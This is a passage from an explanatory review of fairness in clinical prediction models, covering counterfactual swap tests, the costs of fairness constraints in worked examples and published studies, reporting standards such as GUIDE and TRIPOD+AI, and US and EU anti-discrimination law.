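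Zanna and colleagues illustrate the card with US census data on income. One algorithm found both direct and indirect paths from sex to income. Another found a direct path from sex but none from race. A third could establish the direction of a path only for marital status. The second result shows only that the algorithm found no such path from race in these data, which contain no direct measure of discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal schooling. An analyst who used only that algorithm might wrongly report the result as showing that race does not affect income.

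This approach would leave the direct effect of gender in the heart failure data unresolved. An unresolved effect does not mean that a model trained on the data is fair, and if the possible harm is serious, the uncertainty may justify extra precautions. Zanna and colleagues do not give a general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible, and have not tested whether the cards change what auditors or managers do.

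### Changing only the recorded attribute

The shortcut mentioned earlier, changing only the race or sex in a patient's record, needs no causal graph. *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times* applied this shortcut to a model that predicts which emergency patients will wait at least 30 minutes, using 173,856 visits to a US hospital.

The model missed 24% of long waits among white patients and 15% among Hispanic patients. In separate tests, the researchers relabelled Hispanic patients as white, Black patients as white, women as men, and uninsured patients as insured. They report that the miss rate improved, but in their figures the overall rate was 21% before and after each change.

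Counterfactual fairness requires each patient's prediction to stay the same after relabelling, so an unchanged overall rate cannot establish it. If relabelling made the model miss 100 long waits it had previously detected and detect 100 it had previously missed, the rate would stay the same even though 200 predictions had changed. The study does not report how many predictions changed.

The relabelled records also kept everything that ethnicity might have affected. A Hispanic patient who spoke Spanish became a white patient who spoke Spanish, with the same chronic illnesses and lack of a family doctor. Language matters because 56% of visits by Spanish speakers involved a long wait, compared with 47% for English speakers. A full counterfactual would have to consider whether the patient, if white, would have spoken English.

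Evaluators can take the same shortcut with a language model that gives medical advice, by changing "man" to "woman" in a case description and comparing the answers. But the rest of the description may still reflect the patient's original sex. If doctors investigate chest pain more thoroughly in men, a note about a man will contain more test results, and changing one word will not remove them. Language models can also give different answers to identical text, so evaluators should run each version several times and check whether answers differ more between versions than between runs of the same version.

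### Changing race in an X-ray

An X-ray has no entry for race that an evaluator could change, although a computer can often infer race from the image. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained an image generator to produce versions of a chest X-ray that differ in apparent race. The generator converts an image into a set of numbers, removes information that predicts the patient's self-reported race, and rebuilds the image for a chosen race. The researchers then use a statistical test to check whether a diagnostic model's predictions depend on the chosen race.

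The researchers applied the test to 100 diagnostic models for each of two public collections of X-rays. It detected about 96% of the strongly biased models and flagged about 15% of the least biased ones. In simulated data, where the researchers knew the correct answer, the figures were 96% and 22%. Some of the least biased models may have been flagged correctly, because they could still depend on race to some extent.

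The results for real X-rays are less certain than those figures suggest. Nobody knows how a patient's X-ray would look if the patient were of another race, so Ma and colleagues used their own generator's representation of the images to decide which models were biased. The autoencoder in the Stanford experiment had a similar weakness.

A separate classifier could barely distinguish the generated images from real ones, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58. But this check used only images of healthy patients, so it does not show that the generator preserves signs of disease. If an enlarged heart is more common in one group, heart size helps to predict race, and the generator may alter heart size when it alters race. A good diagnostic model should then change its prediction, and the test would wrongly count this as bias. Ma and colleagues warn that imperfect separation of race from disease could make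 the test reject a fair model or accept an unfair one, and they recommend that radiologists inspect the images.

### What passing and failing show

A model passes a swap test if its predictions stay the same when a label, word or image feature is changed. A pass shows that the model does not respond to that change in the cases tested. A model that does not use race as an input will always pass when only the race field changes, so the cost-based algorithm for care management programmes would have passed despite its bias.

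A model can also pass a test because the test changed the wrong variables. The check in *KAISEN* that shifts proxies for group membership classified all 144 simulated cases correctly when it had the right variables. In a separate test with the wrong variables, it identified none of 48 cases and gave no warning. A hospital could easily mistake such a result for evidence of fairness.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. If changing only the race field changes the prediction, the model uses race directly for patients with that record. In a language model that is supposed to ignore race, this is good evidence of a fault, provided that the difference is larger than the model's ordinary variation. The evaluator should report how many patients would receive different care as well as whether the difference is statistically significant, because a large test can detect a difference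 too small to affect anyone's care.

However, using an attribute directly can be appropriate. The current kidney function equation fails a swap test for sex because women and men with the same creatinine level usually have different kidney function. A model that corrects for missed diagnoses in an underserved group also fails, as in the earlier example. Loi and colleagues similarly treat a different result in another group as necessary but not sufficient for discrimination. The hospital still has to ask why the model uses the attribute and whether this makes its predictions more accurate for the patients concerned.

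### The minimum evidence

Anyone who claims that a model is counterfactually fair should first state the intervention. "If the patient had been white" is too vague, because it could refer to a change in the recorded race, a doctor's perception of it, an oximeter reading or everything that race has affected since birth, and each requires different evidence. Kasirzadeh and Smart list ten questions to answer beforehand, including which view of race the analyst has adopted, whom the analyst consulted about it, and what is lost by reducing race to a single variable.

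If the claim involves effects on other variables, the analyst also needs a causal graph and a reason for each arrow that matters to the conclusion. The reason might come from a randomised trial, the order of events or knowledge of how a clinic works. The analyst also needs a reason for leaving an arrow out, because doing so assumes there is no direct effect. An algorithm can generate possible graphs, but a graph is weak evidence if a different algorithm or another sample of patients produces a different one.

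The analyst should then vary the assumptions that the data cannot test. Valério and colleagues vary the graph, and they cite other work that keeps the graph fixed and varies the strength of hidden common causes. The analyst can also vary how a person's background would act in another group. In the blood pressure example, if sex affects blood pressure and nothing has distorted the sample, the shared and separate causes models are the two extremes that fit the records. A woman with high blood pressure has a predicted risk of 30%. If she were a man, her average predicted risk could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, so the data cannot show whether the model is counterfactually fair to her.

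A woman without high blood pressure has a predicted risk of 10%, and her average prediction as a man would be between 15% and 20%, depending on which causes are shared. The model is not counterfactually fair to her at either extreme, but this conclusion does depend on the sample. If the hospital's records omit healthy men, complete records might have given her a prediction of 10% as either a woman or a man, so the analyst should check who is missing before reporting the result as stable.

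## What fairness constraints cost, and which patients bear the cost

Developers have to change the model or its thresholds to meet whichever fairness criterion a hospital chooses. Some patients will get different treatment as a result, and those made worse off may belong to the group the change was meant to help.

### How developers impose a constraint

Before training, developers can give some patients' records more weight, or transform the inputs so that they no longer correlate with the sensitive attribute. During training, they can add a penalty for inequality:

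Loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

In the blood pressure example, the average risk is 20% in group A, 14% in group B and 17% overall. A simple penalty for violating demographic parity would be λ(0.03² + 0.03²), or 0.0018λ. As λ grows, the model lowers its predictions for group A and raises them for group B, even though the original predictions were correct. To penalise violations of equalised odds, developers compare the groups' predictions separately among people with and without the outcome.

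After training, developers can set a different threshold for each group. This doesn't change the predicted risks, but the hospital has to know which group each new patient belongs to.

### The cost in the blood pressure example

Doctors in the example treat everyone whose risk of a heart attack is above 20%. They therefore treat 75% of the people in group A who would have a heart attack without treatment, and 43% of those in group B. At this threshold, the harm of four needless treatments equals the benefit of one useful one. The table shows net benefit per 1,000 people in each group.

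| Policy | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Net benefit, A | Net benefit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone above 20% | 75% | 43% | 62.5 | 25.0 |
| Leave 214 high-risk people in A untreated | 43% | 43% | 35.7 | 25.0 |
| Also treat 450 low-risk people in B | 75% | 75% | 62.5 | −31.3 |
| Equalise false positive rates too | 53% | 53% | 44.0 | 7.7 |

Equalising at 43% is levelling down, because 214 people in group A, each with a 30% risk, lose a worthwhile treatment and no one in group B benefits.

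Equalising the true positive rates at 75% means treating 56% of group B's low-risk people, whose risk is 10%. Group B's net benefit falls below zero, so the group would be better off if doctors treated none of its members. Raising the lower true positive rate harms only the group that had it.

Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. The version with the highest total net benefit makes both groups worse off, because it leaves about 148 high-risk people in group A untreated and treats about 138 low-risk people in group B.

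### Penalties tested on hospital records

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, looked for such losses in real data. They used the records of 198,644 patients at Stanford, insurance claims for about 8.1 million people, and records of 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston. Their models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. They tried six penalties, each at ten strengths, on 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute.

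With few exceptions, stronger penalties for violating equal opportunity or equalised odds reduced performance in every group, and they generally made the predicted risks less accurate. At full strength, one penalty meant to bring the readmission model closer to equal opportunity for women and men instead increased the measured gap from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

Penalties for violating demographic parity had more varied effects. The original readmission model had an AUC of 0.66 among Black patients, compared with 0.71 among White patients and 0.77 to 0.80 in the other groups. A fairly strong penalty seems to have helped, raising the AUC among Black patients to 0.69.

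This gain may be due to chance, because the test set contained only about 45 readmissions among Black patients and the researchers had tried many penalties. The original model was well calibrated on average in every group, so the low AUC suggests that its inputs contained too little information about which Black patients would be readmitted. More informative inputs might have helped more than a penalty.

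Pfohl and colleagues note that penalising gaps between patient groups may reduce model performance more than setting a firm limit on those gaps would, but they did not test methods that set such a limit.

### The cost in statin decisions

In their 2022 study of statin decisions, Pfohl and colleagues found no consistent gain in net benefit from training for fairness. They used US insurance claims for people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. They applied treatment thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, and assumed that a statin reduces ten-year risk by 27.5%.

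Their first experiment tested ways to help the groups for which the model performed worst. Some methods trained a separate model for each group or penalised differences in performance. Others applied the maximin principle by giving more weight to groups with larger errors after each round of training. For example, if two groups start with equal weights and have errors of 0.5 and 0.3, their weights might become 55% and 45%.

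Ordinary training on everyone's data usually gave each group its highest AUC. Some alternatives slightly raised net benefit at the original thresholds, but only because they improved calibration. This advantage disappeared in every group once the researchers adjusted the thresholds to correct for miscalibration. A method designed to help the worst-served group may therefore fail to do so.

The second experiment penalised violations of equalised odds. The unpenalised model slightly overestimated risk, and a light penalty improved its calibration with little or no loss of net benefit. Strong penalties reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group, mainly because they pushed predictions towards the average. The model then overestimated risk for low-risk people and underestimated it for high-risk people.

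Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the lost benefit, but the error rates then became at least as unequal as they had been under ordinary training.

A similar distortion appeared when a model was penalised for violating equalised odds in data on 25,619 people from six US cohort studies. People with a predicted ten-year risk of 7.5% had an actual risk of about 4%, while those with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 44% (95% confidence interval 33% to 54%). Doctors following the guideline would have offered statins to people at low risk and withheld intensive treatment from some at high risk. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.827 to 0.822, so a developer who checked just the AUC would have missed the problem.

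Recalibrating the model separately for each group made the predictions accurate at the 7.5% threshold but widened the differences between groups in missed cases. At the 20% threshold, it made the predictions less accurate for some groups, possibly because few people had risks that high.

Later work has emphasised benefit more and equal performance less. In their diabetes study, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also trained a separate model for each ethnic group, adding data from similar patients in other groups. These models performed about as well as a single model that included ethnicity.

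Developers may also be able to train models to maximise net benefit directly. Net benefit changes abruptly when a prediction crosses the decision threshold, which makes it hard to use in training. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smooth approximation that avoids this problem. The method targets net benefit at a chosen threshold and does not target fairness between groups.

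### Did a correction help in bladder cancer?

*Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* seems at first to show that a model can be made fairer without drawbacks. The researchers used the records of 16,481 US patients to predict who would die within five years of having their bladder removed. They measured fairness with an equalised odds ratio, which is 1 when true and false positive rates are the same in all groups. They compared three corrections, one applied before training, one during and one after.

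| Model | Equalised odds ratio | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.619 | 97.0% | 83.0% | 76.5% |
| Inputs transformed before training | 0.750 | 96.6% | 81.9% | 76.6% |
| Patients reweighted during training | 0.667 | 96.3% | 80.7% | 76.7% |
| Group thresholds set after training | 0.750 | 95.8% | 88.9% | 74.2% |

The researchers chose the model with transformed inputs. Its ratio was higher than the original's and its overall performance was almost the same.

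However, the original model predicted death for about 93% of patients. About 75% of patients died, so a rule that predicted death for everyone would have an accuracy of about 75% and a perfect equalised odds ratio of 1. The study's main performance measure, the F1 score, combines the true positive rate with the positive predictive value. It would barely distinguish that rule from the original model, with scores of 0.854 and 0.860 respectively.

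The ratio also depends on very small groups. The test set had 39 Asian patients, about ten of them women. Only about three of these women probably survived five years, so changing one prediction could move their false positive rate by about 33 percentage points. The study found no significant change in the F1 score of any group defined by race and sex. It therefore gives little reason to think the correction helped patients.

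Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues provide a better example of a correction that helped. They added ethnicity to their diabetes model, which made its predictions more accurate without requiring any measure to be equal across groups.

### A theorem about causal fairness

Causal fairness criteria can also reduce benefit. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove that policies satisfying counterfactual equalised odds, counterfactual fairness or path-specific fairness are almost always "strongly Pareto dominated". This means that there is another policy, within the same budget, that every stakeholder in a broad class would prefer.

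Their example is a college that can admit a fixed share of applicants. Each stakeholder values each applicant at their chance of graduating if admitted, plus a bonus if the applicant belongs to an under-represented group. Stakeholders may disagree about the size of the bonus, which can be zero. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each causally fair policy produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than some alternative policy.

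Suppose a care programme has a fixed number of places, and fairness requires that people whom the programme would help are selected at the same rate in two groups, and likewise for people whom it would not help.

1. Within each group, everyone wants the places to go to the people most likely to benefit. Any policy that cannot be improved for everyone therefore sets one threshold per group.
2. Equal selection rates among people whom the programme would help tie one group's threshold to the other's.
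3. The number of places then determines both thresholds.
4. The selection rates among people whom the programme would not help must now match as well, but nothing is left to adjust. They will match only by coincidence.

"Almost always" is used here in a technical sense, meaning that exceptions exist but depend on coincidences in the distribution of patients. A similar result holds for ordinary equalised odds, so the problem is not specific to causal definitions.

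Counterfactual fairness can have a more extreme consequence, which is that the hospital has to allocate places by lottery. Suppose the patient with the highest chance of a place, 30%, could have had any medical record in the other group. Counterfactual fairness requires the average chance across those possible records to be 30% too. Since no record can give a chance above 30%, each must give exactly 30%. The same argument then applies to everyone else, so all patients have the same chance. If the record also includes age, which race does not affect, the hospital may select by age but by nothing else.

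The lottery result holds only if a patient could have had many different records in the other group. It does not apply to the earlier example, in which everyone in the underserved group had exactly two fewer recorded diagnoses. The hospital could add two diagnoses to each of their records and still rank patients by illness. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such fixed differences are rare, which seems even more likely to be true in medicine than in college admissions.

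### Which clinical decisions fit the theorem

The main theorem assumes that stakeholders agree on who would benefit and on how to rank people within each group. Statin decisions nearly meet this assumption when patients have similar preferences, because higher risk usually means larger benefit. If there are enough statins for everyone who would benefit, the argument is simpler, because all stakeholders would treat exactly those people.

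Agreement is less likely when care is scarce. In a care management programme, one manager may want to help the sickest patients and another to prevent the most expensive hospital stays. These managers would rank patients differently even within a group. Doctors allocating organs or intensive care beds may similarly disagree about whether to favour the sickest patients or those likely to live longest. When decision-makers disagree like this, the theorem does not show that everyone would reject the fair policy.

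The theorem also assumes that value depends only on which people are selected. It therefore does not cover stakeholders who value equal error rates in themselves and would accept worse outcomes to get them, as some members of an ethics committee might.

Benefit must also vary smoothly between patients, as it usually does with a continuous risk score. If a triage system sorts patients into only three or four levels, many patients tie, and a fair policy is more likely to be efficient.

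The theorem does not give the size of the loss, which could be large or too small to matter. The college example uses simulated applicants, so a hospital would have to estimate the loss for its own patients.

### When the records exaggerate the cost

A defender of fairness constraints can reply that all these losses depend on how researchers measure benefit. If the recorded outcome understates illness in one group, a constraint that increases net benefit may appear to reduce it.

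Suppose doctors record every heart attack in group A but only half of those in group B, regardless of the person's blood pressure. People in group B with high blood pressure then have a recorded risk of 15%, which is below the treatment threshold. The net benefit of treating these 200 people is −12.5 per 1,000 people in the group when calculated from the records, but the true figure is +25. A constraint that led doctors to treat them would therefore appear harmful even though it helped.

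Pfohl and colleagues accept this point and recommend finding an outcome measure without the bias.

*Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of their 2026 review, raises the same problem for fairness metrics. Of the 62 metrics in the preprint, 47 compare a model's performance across groups. Using these 47 means accepting the recorded outcomes as fair, which can preserve existing inequalities.

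The reply weakens the evidence against constraints, but it does not show that a particular constraint helps. In the example, the biased model, which uses group membership, would lead doctors to treat nobody in group B, for a true net benefit of zero. Two constraints would leave the group worse off. Equalising true positive rates at 75% would lead doctors to treat all 200 people with high blood pressure and 450 low-risk people, for a true net benefit of −31.3. Demographic parity, with half of each group treated, would give −12.5.

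Leaving group membership out of the model would work better here. The average recorded risk among people with high blood pressure across both groups would be 26%, so doctors would treat all of them. This works only because high blood pressure carries the same true risk in both groups.

The reply is also stronger for some outcomes than for others. Readmission depends on whether a patient can get back to hospital, so it may understate illness among people with poor access to care. Death is much harder to miss, so biased records are unlikely to explain the weak results in the bladder cancer study.

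### Equality, the worst-served group or a minimum standard

Matos and colleagues argue that the meaning of a performance gap between groups depends on how well the model works. If one model has an AUC of 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in another, and a second model has 0.70 and 0.60, the gap is the same, but the second model may be too poor to use for anyone. They would first ask whether the model performs acceptably in every group, judging this by clinical importance and known differences in health.

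Adding a third option to the earlier comparison shows how a minimum standard differs from equality and maximin. Each percentage is the share of cases an alert detects.

| Alert | Group 1 | Group 2 | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | 72% | 68% | Someone who wants equality |
| Best for the worse-served group | 85% | 70% | Someone who follows maximin |
| Most cases detected, if both groups have equally many | 92% | 66% | Someone who wants the most cases found, with a minimum of 65% |

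A minimum standard therefore allows the largest gap of the three. Matos and colleagues warn that even if every group benefits from a model, it may still be a problem that one group benefits less. Models also tend to get worse as patients and clinical practice change, and the groups that benefited least at first may be the first to stop benefiting.

Maximin has a different problem, because the worst-served group depends on what the hospital measures. In the blood pressure example, group B has the lower true positive rate, but group A has more heart attacks. If treatment prevents half of the heart attacks among treated patients, subgroup net benefit is lower in group A (0.83) than in group B (0.87). Levelling group A down to a true positive rate of 43% would therefore harm the group already in worse health.

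A minimum standard also needs a suitable measure. If the hospital required a true positive rate of at least 60% in every group, doctors would have to treat 240 low-risk people in group B, and the group's net benefit would fall from 25 to −5. The hospital could avoid this by requiring the model to have a higher net benefit in every group than either treating everyone or treating nobody. The models for colorectal cancer recurrence would fail this test for Hispanic patients, because following all of them closely had a higher net benefit than using any of the models.

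Any minimum performance standard is hard to enforce in small groups. In a group with ten cases, a model could pass by luck or fail because the estimate is so uncertain. Matos and colleagues point out that most fairness metrics come without confidence intervals and that there is no agreed number of patients for an evaluation. A hospital could require the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the standard, but it would then have to collect more data or withhold the model from small groups that might benefit.

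If a model fails to meet the minimum in one group, the hospital should look for better information before it changes a threshold. Suppose a blood test shows that, among people with normal blood pressure in each group, a quarter have a 25% risk and the rest have a 5% risk. Doctors then also treat the people at 25%. The true positive rate rises from 75% to 91% in group A and from 43% to 79% in group B, so the gap shrinks from 32 points to 12. Net benefit rises from 62.5 to 70.3 in group A and from 25 to 37.5 in group B. The hospital pays for 1,300 blood tests, but nobody loses a treatment they need.

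## Recording and defending the choice under current rules

A hospital that changes a model, or decides to leave a gap between groups, may later have to explain why to patients, a regulator or new staff. It should therefore record which decision the model supports, why the groups differ, which criterion it chose and why, what it assumed, who is likely to be worse off, and when it will review the choice.

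### A completed record

In this invented example, a hospital uses a model to choose 400 of its 8,000 heart failure patients for home visits from a nurse. Staff trained the first version only on the hospital's own admissions. When they added other hospitals' data, they found that 30% of emergency admissions among the most deprived fifth of patients had happened elsewhere, compared with 5% among other patients. They retrained the model on the combined data.

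| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Offer visits to the 400 patients with the highest predicted risk of an emergency admission within a year. Patients compete for places. |
| Groups compared | The most deprived fifth of patients, and everyone else. The model does not use deprivation as an input. |
| Source of the gap | Label bias. The first version's data missed more admissions among deprived patients. |
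| Criterion and reason | Calibration in both groups, with one ranking for everyone. Places are scarce, so a score has to mean the same risk in each group. |
| Alternative rejected | Equal shares. The most deprived fifth would get 80 places, 24 fewer than under the revised ranking. |
| Causal assumptions | The combined data capture nearly all admissions in both groups. The data predate the visits, so visits did not lower the recorded risk. Patients at the highest risk gain most from a visit (untested). |
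| Expected losers | Patients outside the most deprived fifth, who get 48 fewer places than under the first version. |
| Next review | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the number of places changes. |

The file also holds the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Most deprived fifth | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Emergency admissions | 256 | 768 |
| Actual ÷ predicted admissions, first version | 1.42 (1.27 to 1.59) | 1.05 (0.98 to 1.12) |
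| Actual ÷ predicted admissions, revised version | 1.03 (0.92 to 1.15) | 0.99 (0.93 to 1.06) |
| Places, first version | 56 | 344 |
| Places, revised version | 104 | 296 |

A reviewer can now dispute specific entries in the record. The weakest is the untested assumption, because nurses may help patients at moderate risk more than those who are already very ill. The record makes no counterfactual claim about deprivation, so it does not need a causal graph.

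### What GUIDE recommends

*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) gives 31 items of advice on race in clinical prediction models. A panel of 14 experts voted on the items over five meetings and kept those with at least 75% support. Paulus and Kent helped lead the panel, and the guidance adopts their distinction between polar and non-polar decisions.

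GUIDE defines "bias" as a model's predictions being more accurate for some racial groups than for others. "Fairness" concerns whether the decisions based on those predictions systematically favour one group. Bias matters for every kind of decision, but fairness becomes a separate problem mainly when patients compete for limited resources. Ladin and colleagues add that accurate prediction and fair allocation need different expertise.

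To show why unequal error rates are poor evidence of bias, one study simulated two million patients in two groups with outcome rates of 7% and 13%. It then tested the formula that had generated the data. The formula was perfectly calibrated in both groups, but at a threshold of 10% its true positive rate was 42% in one group and 78% in the other. The study recommends using calibration and AUC instead of error rates. Calibration is safer, because AUC also depends on how varied a group's patients are.

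The conditions for using race depend on the decision. For a shared decision, such as whether to have a prostate biopsy, a developer may include race only if it meets three conditions:

- It adds information that other obtainable variables do not provide.
- Its effect is statistically robust.
- It could change the decision for some patients.

When a model is used to ration care, the main consideration should be whether including race reduces disparities. Ladin and colleagues illustrate this with a model of diabetes risk in 1.1 million Americans with prediabetes. If a lifestyle programme admitted the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients would make up 31% of participants with a model that omitted race and 51% with one that included it. The model without race underestimated Black patients' risk, so it ranked some of them below White patients whose risk was lower.

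The third condition for shared decisions is easy to meet, but Coots and colleagues' diabetes study showed that changing decisions may bring little benefit on average. Ladin and colleagues acknowledge such findings and accept that a model without race may often be preferable even if it is less accurate. A developer should therefore record the gain in net benefit as well as the number of changed decisions.

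Under GUIDE, developers should also explain why they considered race, check whether the outcome means the same thing in every group, and report how they defined race. Clinicians should tell patients when a model uses race. The panel chose not to rely on causal definitions of fairness because their assumptions are hard to verify. It also did not prescribe a method for choosing between a model with race and one without it, so two hospitals could follow GUIDE and choose different models.

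### Reporting and appraisal standards

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list what a published study of a prediction model should report. Their checklist has 27 items and applies to simple regression as well as machine learning. Several items concern differences between groups. Researchers should:

- describe known health inequalities between groups
- state whether they prepared the data and assessed the outcome in the same way for every group
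- describe any method they used to make the model fairer, and why they chose it
- report performance in key groups, with confidence intervals
- discuss fairness when they interpret the results.

The checklist governs reporting, not the model itself. A study that did nothing about fairness could comply by saying so.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging whether a study is sound. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. None names a fairness criterion, but several cover causes of unequal performance, such as an unrepresentative dataset or differences in how researchers measured outcomes across participants.

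The tool's "risk of bias" rating describes how far a study's performance figures might be systematically wrong. A careful evaluation that finds a large performance gap between women and men can therefore have a low risk of bias. Moons and colleagues use a separate term, "algorithmic bias", for a model that benefits or disadvantages certain groups without justification.

*Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* (Siddique, Evans and colleagues, 2023) adds ten questions about race and ethnicity to the original 2019 version of PROBAST. They cover, for example, whether researchers gave a reason for using race, whether one group had more missing data or shorter follow-up, and whether the outcome was a poor proxy for need. Another question is whether each group had enough outcomes to assess the model, and the guidance cites a recommended minimum of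 100 for validation studies. The colorectal cancer study fell short of that minimum for Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, who had about 60 recurrences.

Siddique and colleagues tried an early set of questions on four models, including the cardiovascular equations that PREVENT later replaced. Those equations kept their overall rating of "high risk of bias" because they had already failed the ordinary questions. The extra questions did reveal that the developers had dropped participants with missing data and that the equation for Black patients was based on few cardiovascular events. It also did not allow for deaths from other causes, which probably overestimated cardiovascular risk more for Black patients than for White patients. The final questions are based on a small consultation, in which only nine of the 21 experts surveyed replied. All nine were from US institutions, and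 just one described themselves as an expert in health equity.

### What published models report

Few influential studies would have met these standards. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, the 2025 scoping review, none of the 45 articles evaluated a fairness metric. The reviewers had expected the 22 articles on COVID-19 to do better than the 23 on cardiovascular disease, because fairness metrics were already well known when the pandemic began.

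Six of the cardiovascular articles and two of the COVID-19 articles had separate models by sex, but no article had separate models by race or ethnicity. In 13 of the 14 cardiovascular articles with data on race or ethnicity, more than half of the participants came from a single racial or ethnic group.

Comparisons of AUC by sex or race were fairly common in the reviewed articles, but few discussed what the differences meant for fairness. The reviewers also classed calibration as a measure of general performance, so they could have counted a study that followed GUIDE and reported calibration by race as having no fairness metric. They looked only at highly cited articles and searched before TRIPOD+AI appeared, so their results cannot show whether it has changed practice.

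### United States law

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to health programmes and adds sex, age and disability.

In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a Section 1557 rule that covers "patient care decision support tools". The term includes any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to a neural network. As published, the relevant section (45 CFR 92.210) imposes three duties on hospitals and other covered organisations:

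- They must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second and third duties took effect in May 2025. The rule does not require hospitals to remove race or any other input. A search for tools that use race would miss some of the worst cases, such as the algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness. The general ban still covers those cases.

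A federal court has since vacated provisions of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to include gender identity, according to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026). In the headline of its June 2026 announcement, HHS said that core protections remained in effect. The ruling therefore gives hospitals no reason to stop checking tools that use race, age or disability.

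Title VI enforcement has changed more. HHS regulations used to prohibit practices that had a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one (known as disparate impact). In July 2026 HHS ended this form of liability with immediate effect. The Department of Justice (2025) had already removed similar provisions from its regulations. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. A hospital that knows about a disparity and leaves it in place should therefore record why.

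LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* describes the change as limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so claims about unintended racial effects may become harder there too. HHS made the July change without first inviting public comment. Because the rules can change this quickly, the file should record the date someone last checked them.

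### European Union law

European developers may not even have the data to look for a gap. EU data protection law restricts the use of information on racial or ethnic origin and on health. Ladin and colleagues add that some countries, including France and the Netherlands, have laws against collecting data on race or ethnicity.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, who may process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. Age and sex are not in the restricted categories, so comparing women and men does not require this exception, though ordinary data protection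 rules still apply.

Many clinical prediction models count as high-risk under the EU AI Act because they are medical devices that need outside assessment. The Act also lists emergency triage systems as high-risk. The 2024 text applied the high-risk rules to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. It also proposed letting more organisations use sensitive data to look for bias. Developers should take the dates from the latest consolidated version of the Act, because the 2024 text may be out of date.

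The exception covers finding and correcting bias, but it does not settle whether a hospital may then treat patients differently by ethnicity. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers health care and bars less favourable treatment on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. It lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantage, but a hospital acting alone might struggle to rely on that provision.

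### When a correction treats groups differently

The conflict is clearest when patients compete for limited places. In the earlier example of a care programme with 50 places, equalising selection rates moved five places from group A to group B. If the groups are racial, five people in group A can say they would have had a place had they belonged to group B. The hospital may have a good clinical reason for its rule, but it is openly treating people differently by race.

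US hospitals have also lost a provision that might have helped them defend such a rule. LeadingAge reports that HHS removed the permission to give race "special consideration" to extend a programme's benefits to underserved groups. HHS argued that the old regulations encouraged "racial balancing". Following GUIDE's advice to decide whether to include race in rationing models mainly by whether doing so reduces disparities now carries more legal risk than in 2024. A hospital that follows this advice should state that purpose honestly and get legal advice before using the model.

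Corrections differ in how directly they use race. The last column is a judgement about the likely risk under Title VI, not a statement of settled law.

| Correction | Does the hospital use a patient's race to decide? | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compare performance by race | No | Low |
| Predict a better outcome, or add a better test for everyone | No | Low |
| Penalise racial gaps during training, without race as an input | No, but race shapes the model | Uncertain, especially if the aim is equal shares |
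| Include race as an input, with one threshold | Yes | Higher, though patients with equal predicted risk get equal treatment |
| Set a different threshold for each race | Yes | Highest |

The last two rows can describe the same decisions. Coots and colleagues' race-free diabetes model underestimated risk among Asian people. A clinic could correct this by adding race to the model or by lowering the threshold for Asian people, and might screen the same patients either way. A court could still see the lower threshold as a racial preference. If the clinic uses one, the file should show that it did so to correct an inaccurate prediction, not to reach a particular share of Asian patients.

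Thresholds that equalise error rates are harder to defend in this way because they can treat people differently even when their predicted risks are accurate. They can also harm patients, as the blood pressure example showed, so there are clinical as well as legal objections to them.

Thresholds based on deprivation, like those that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues considered for lung screening, raise fewer problems because neither Title VI nor Section 1557 protects deprivation as such. They would be more open to challenge if a hospital chose deprivation only as a substitute for race. The hospital should therefore record why deprivation itself matters to the decision, for instance because people in deprived areas develop more lung cancer.
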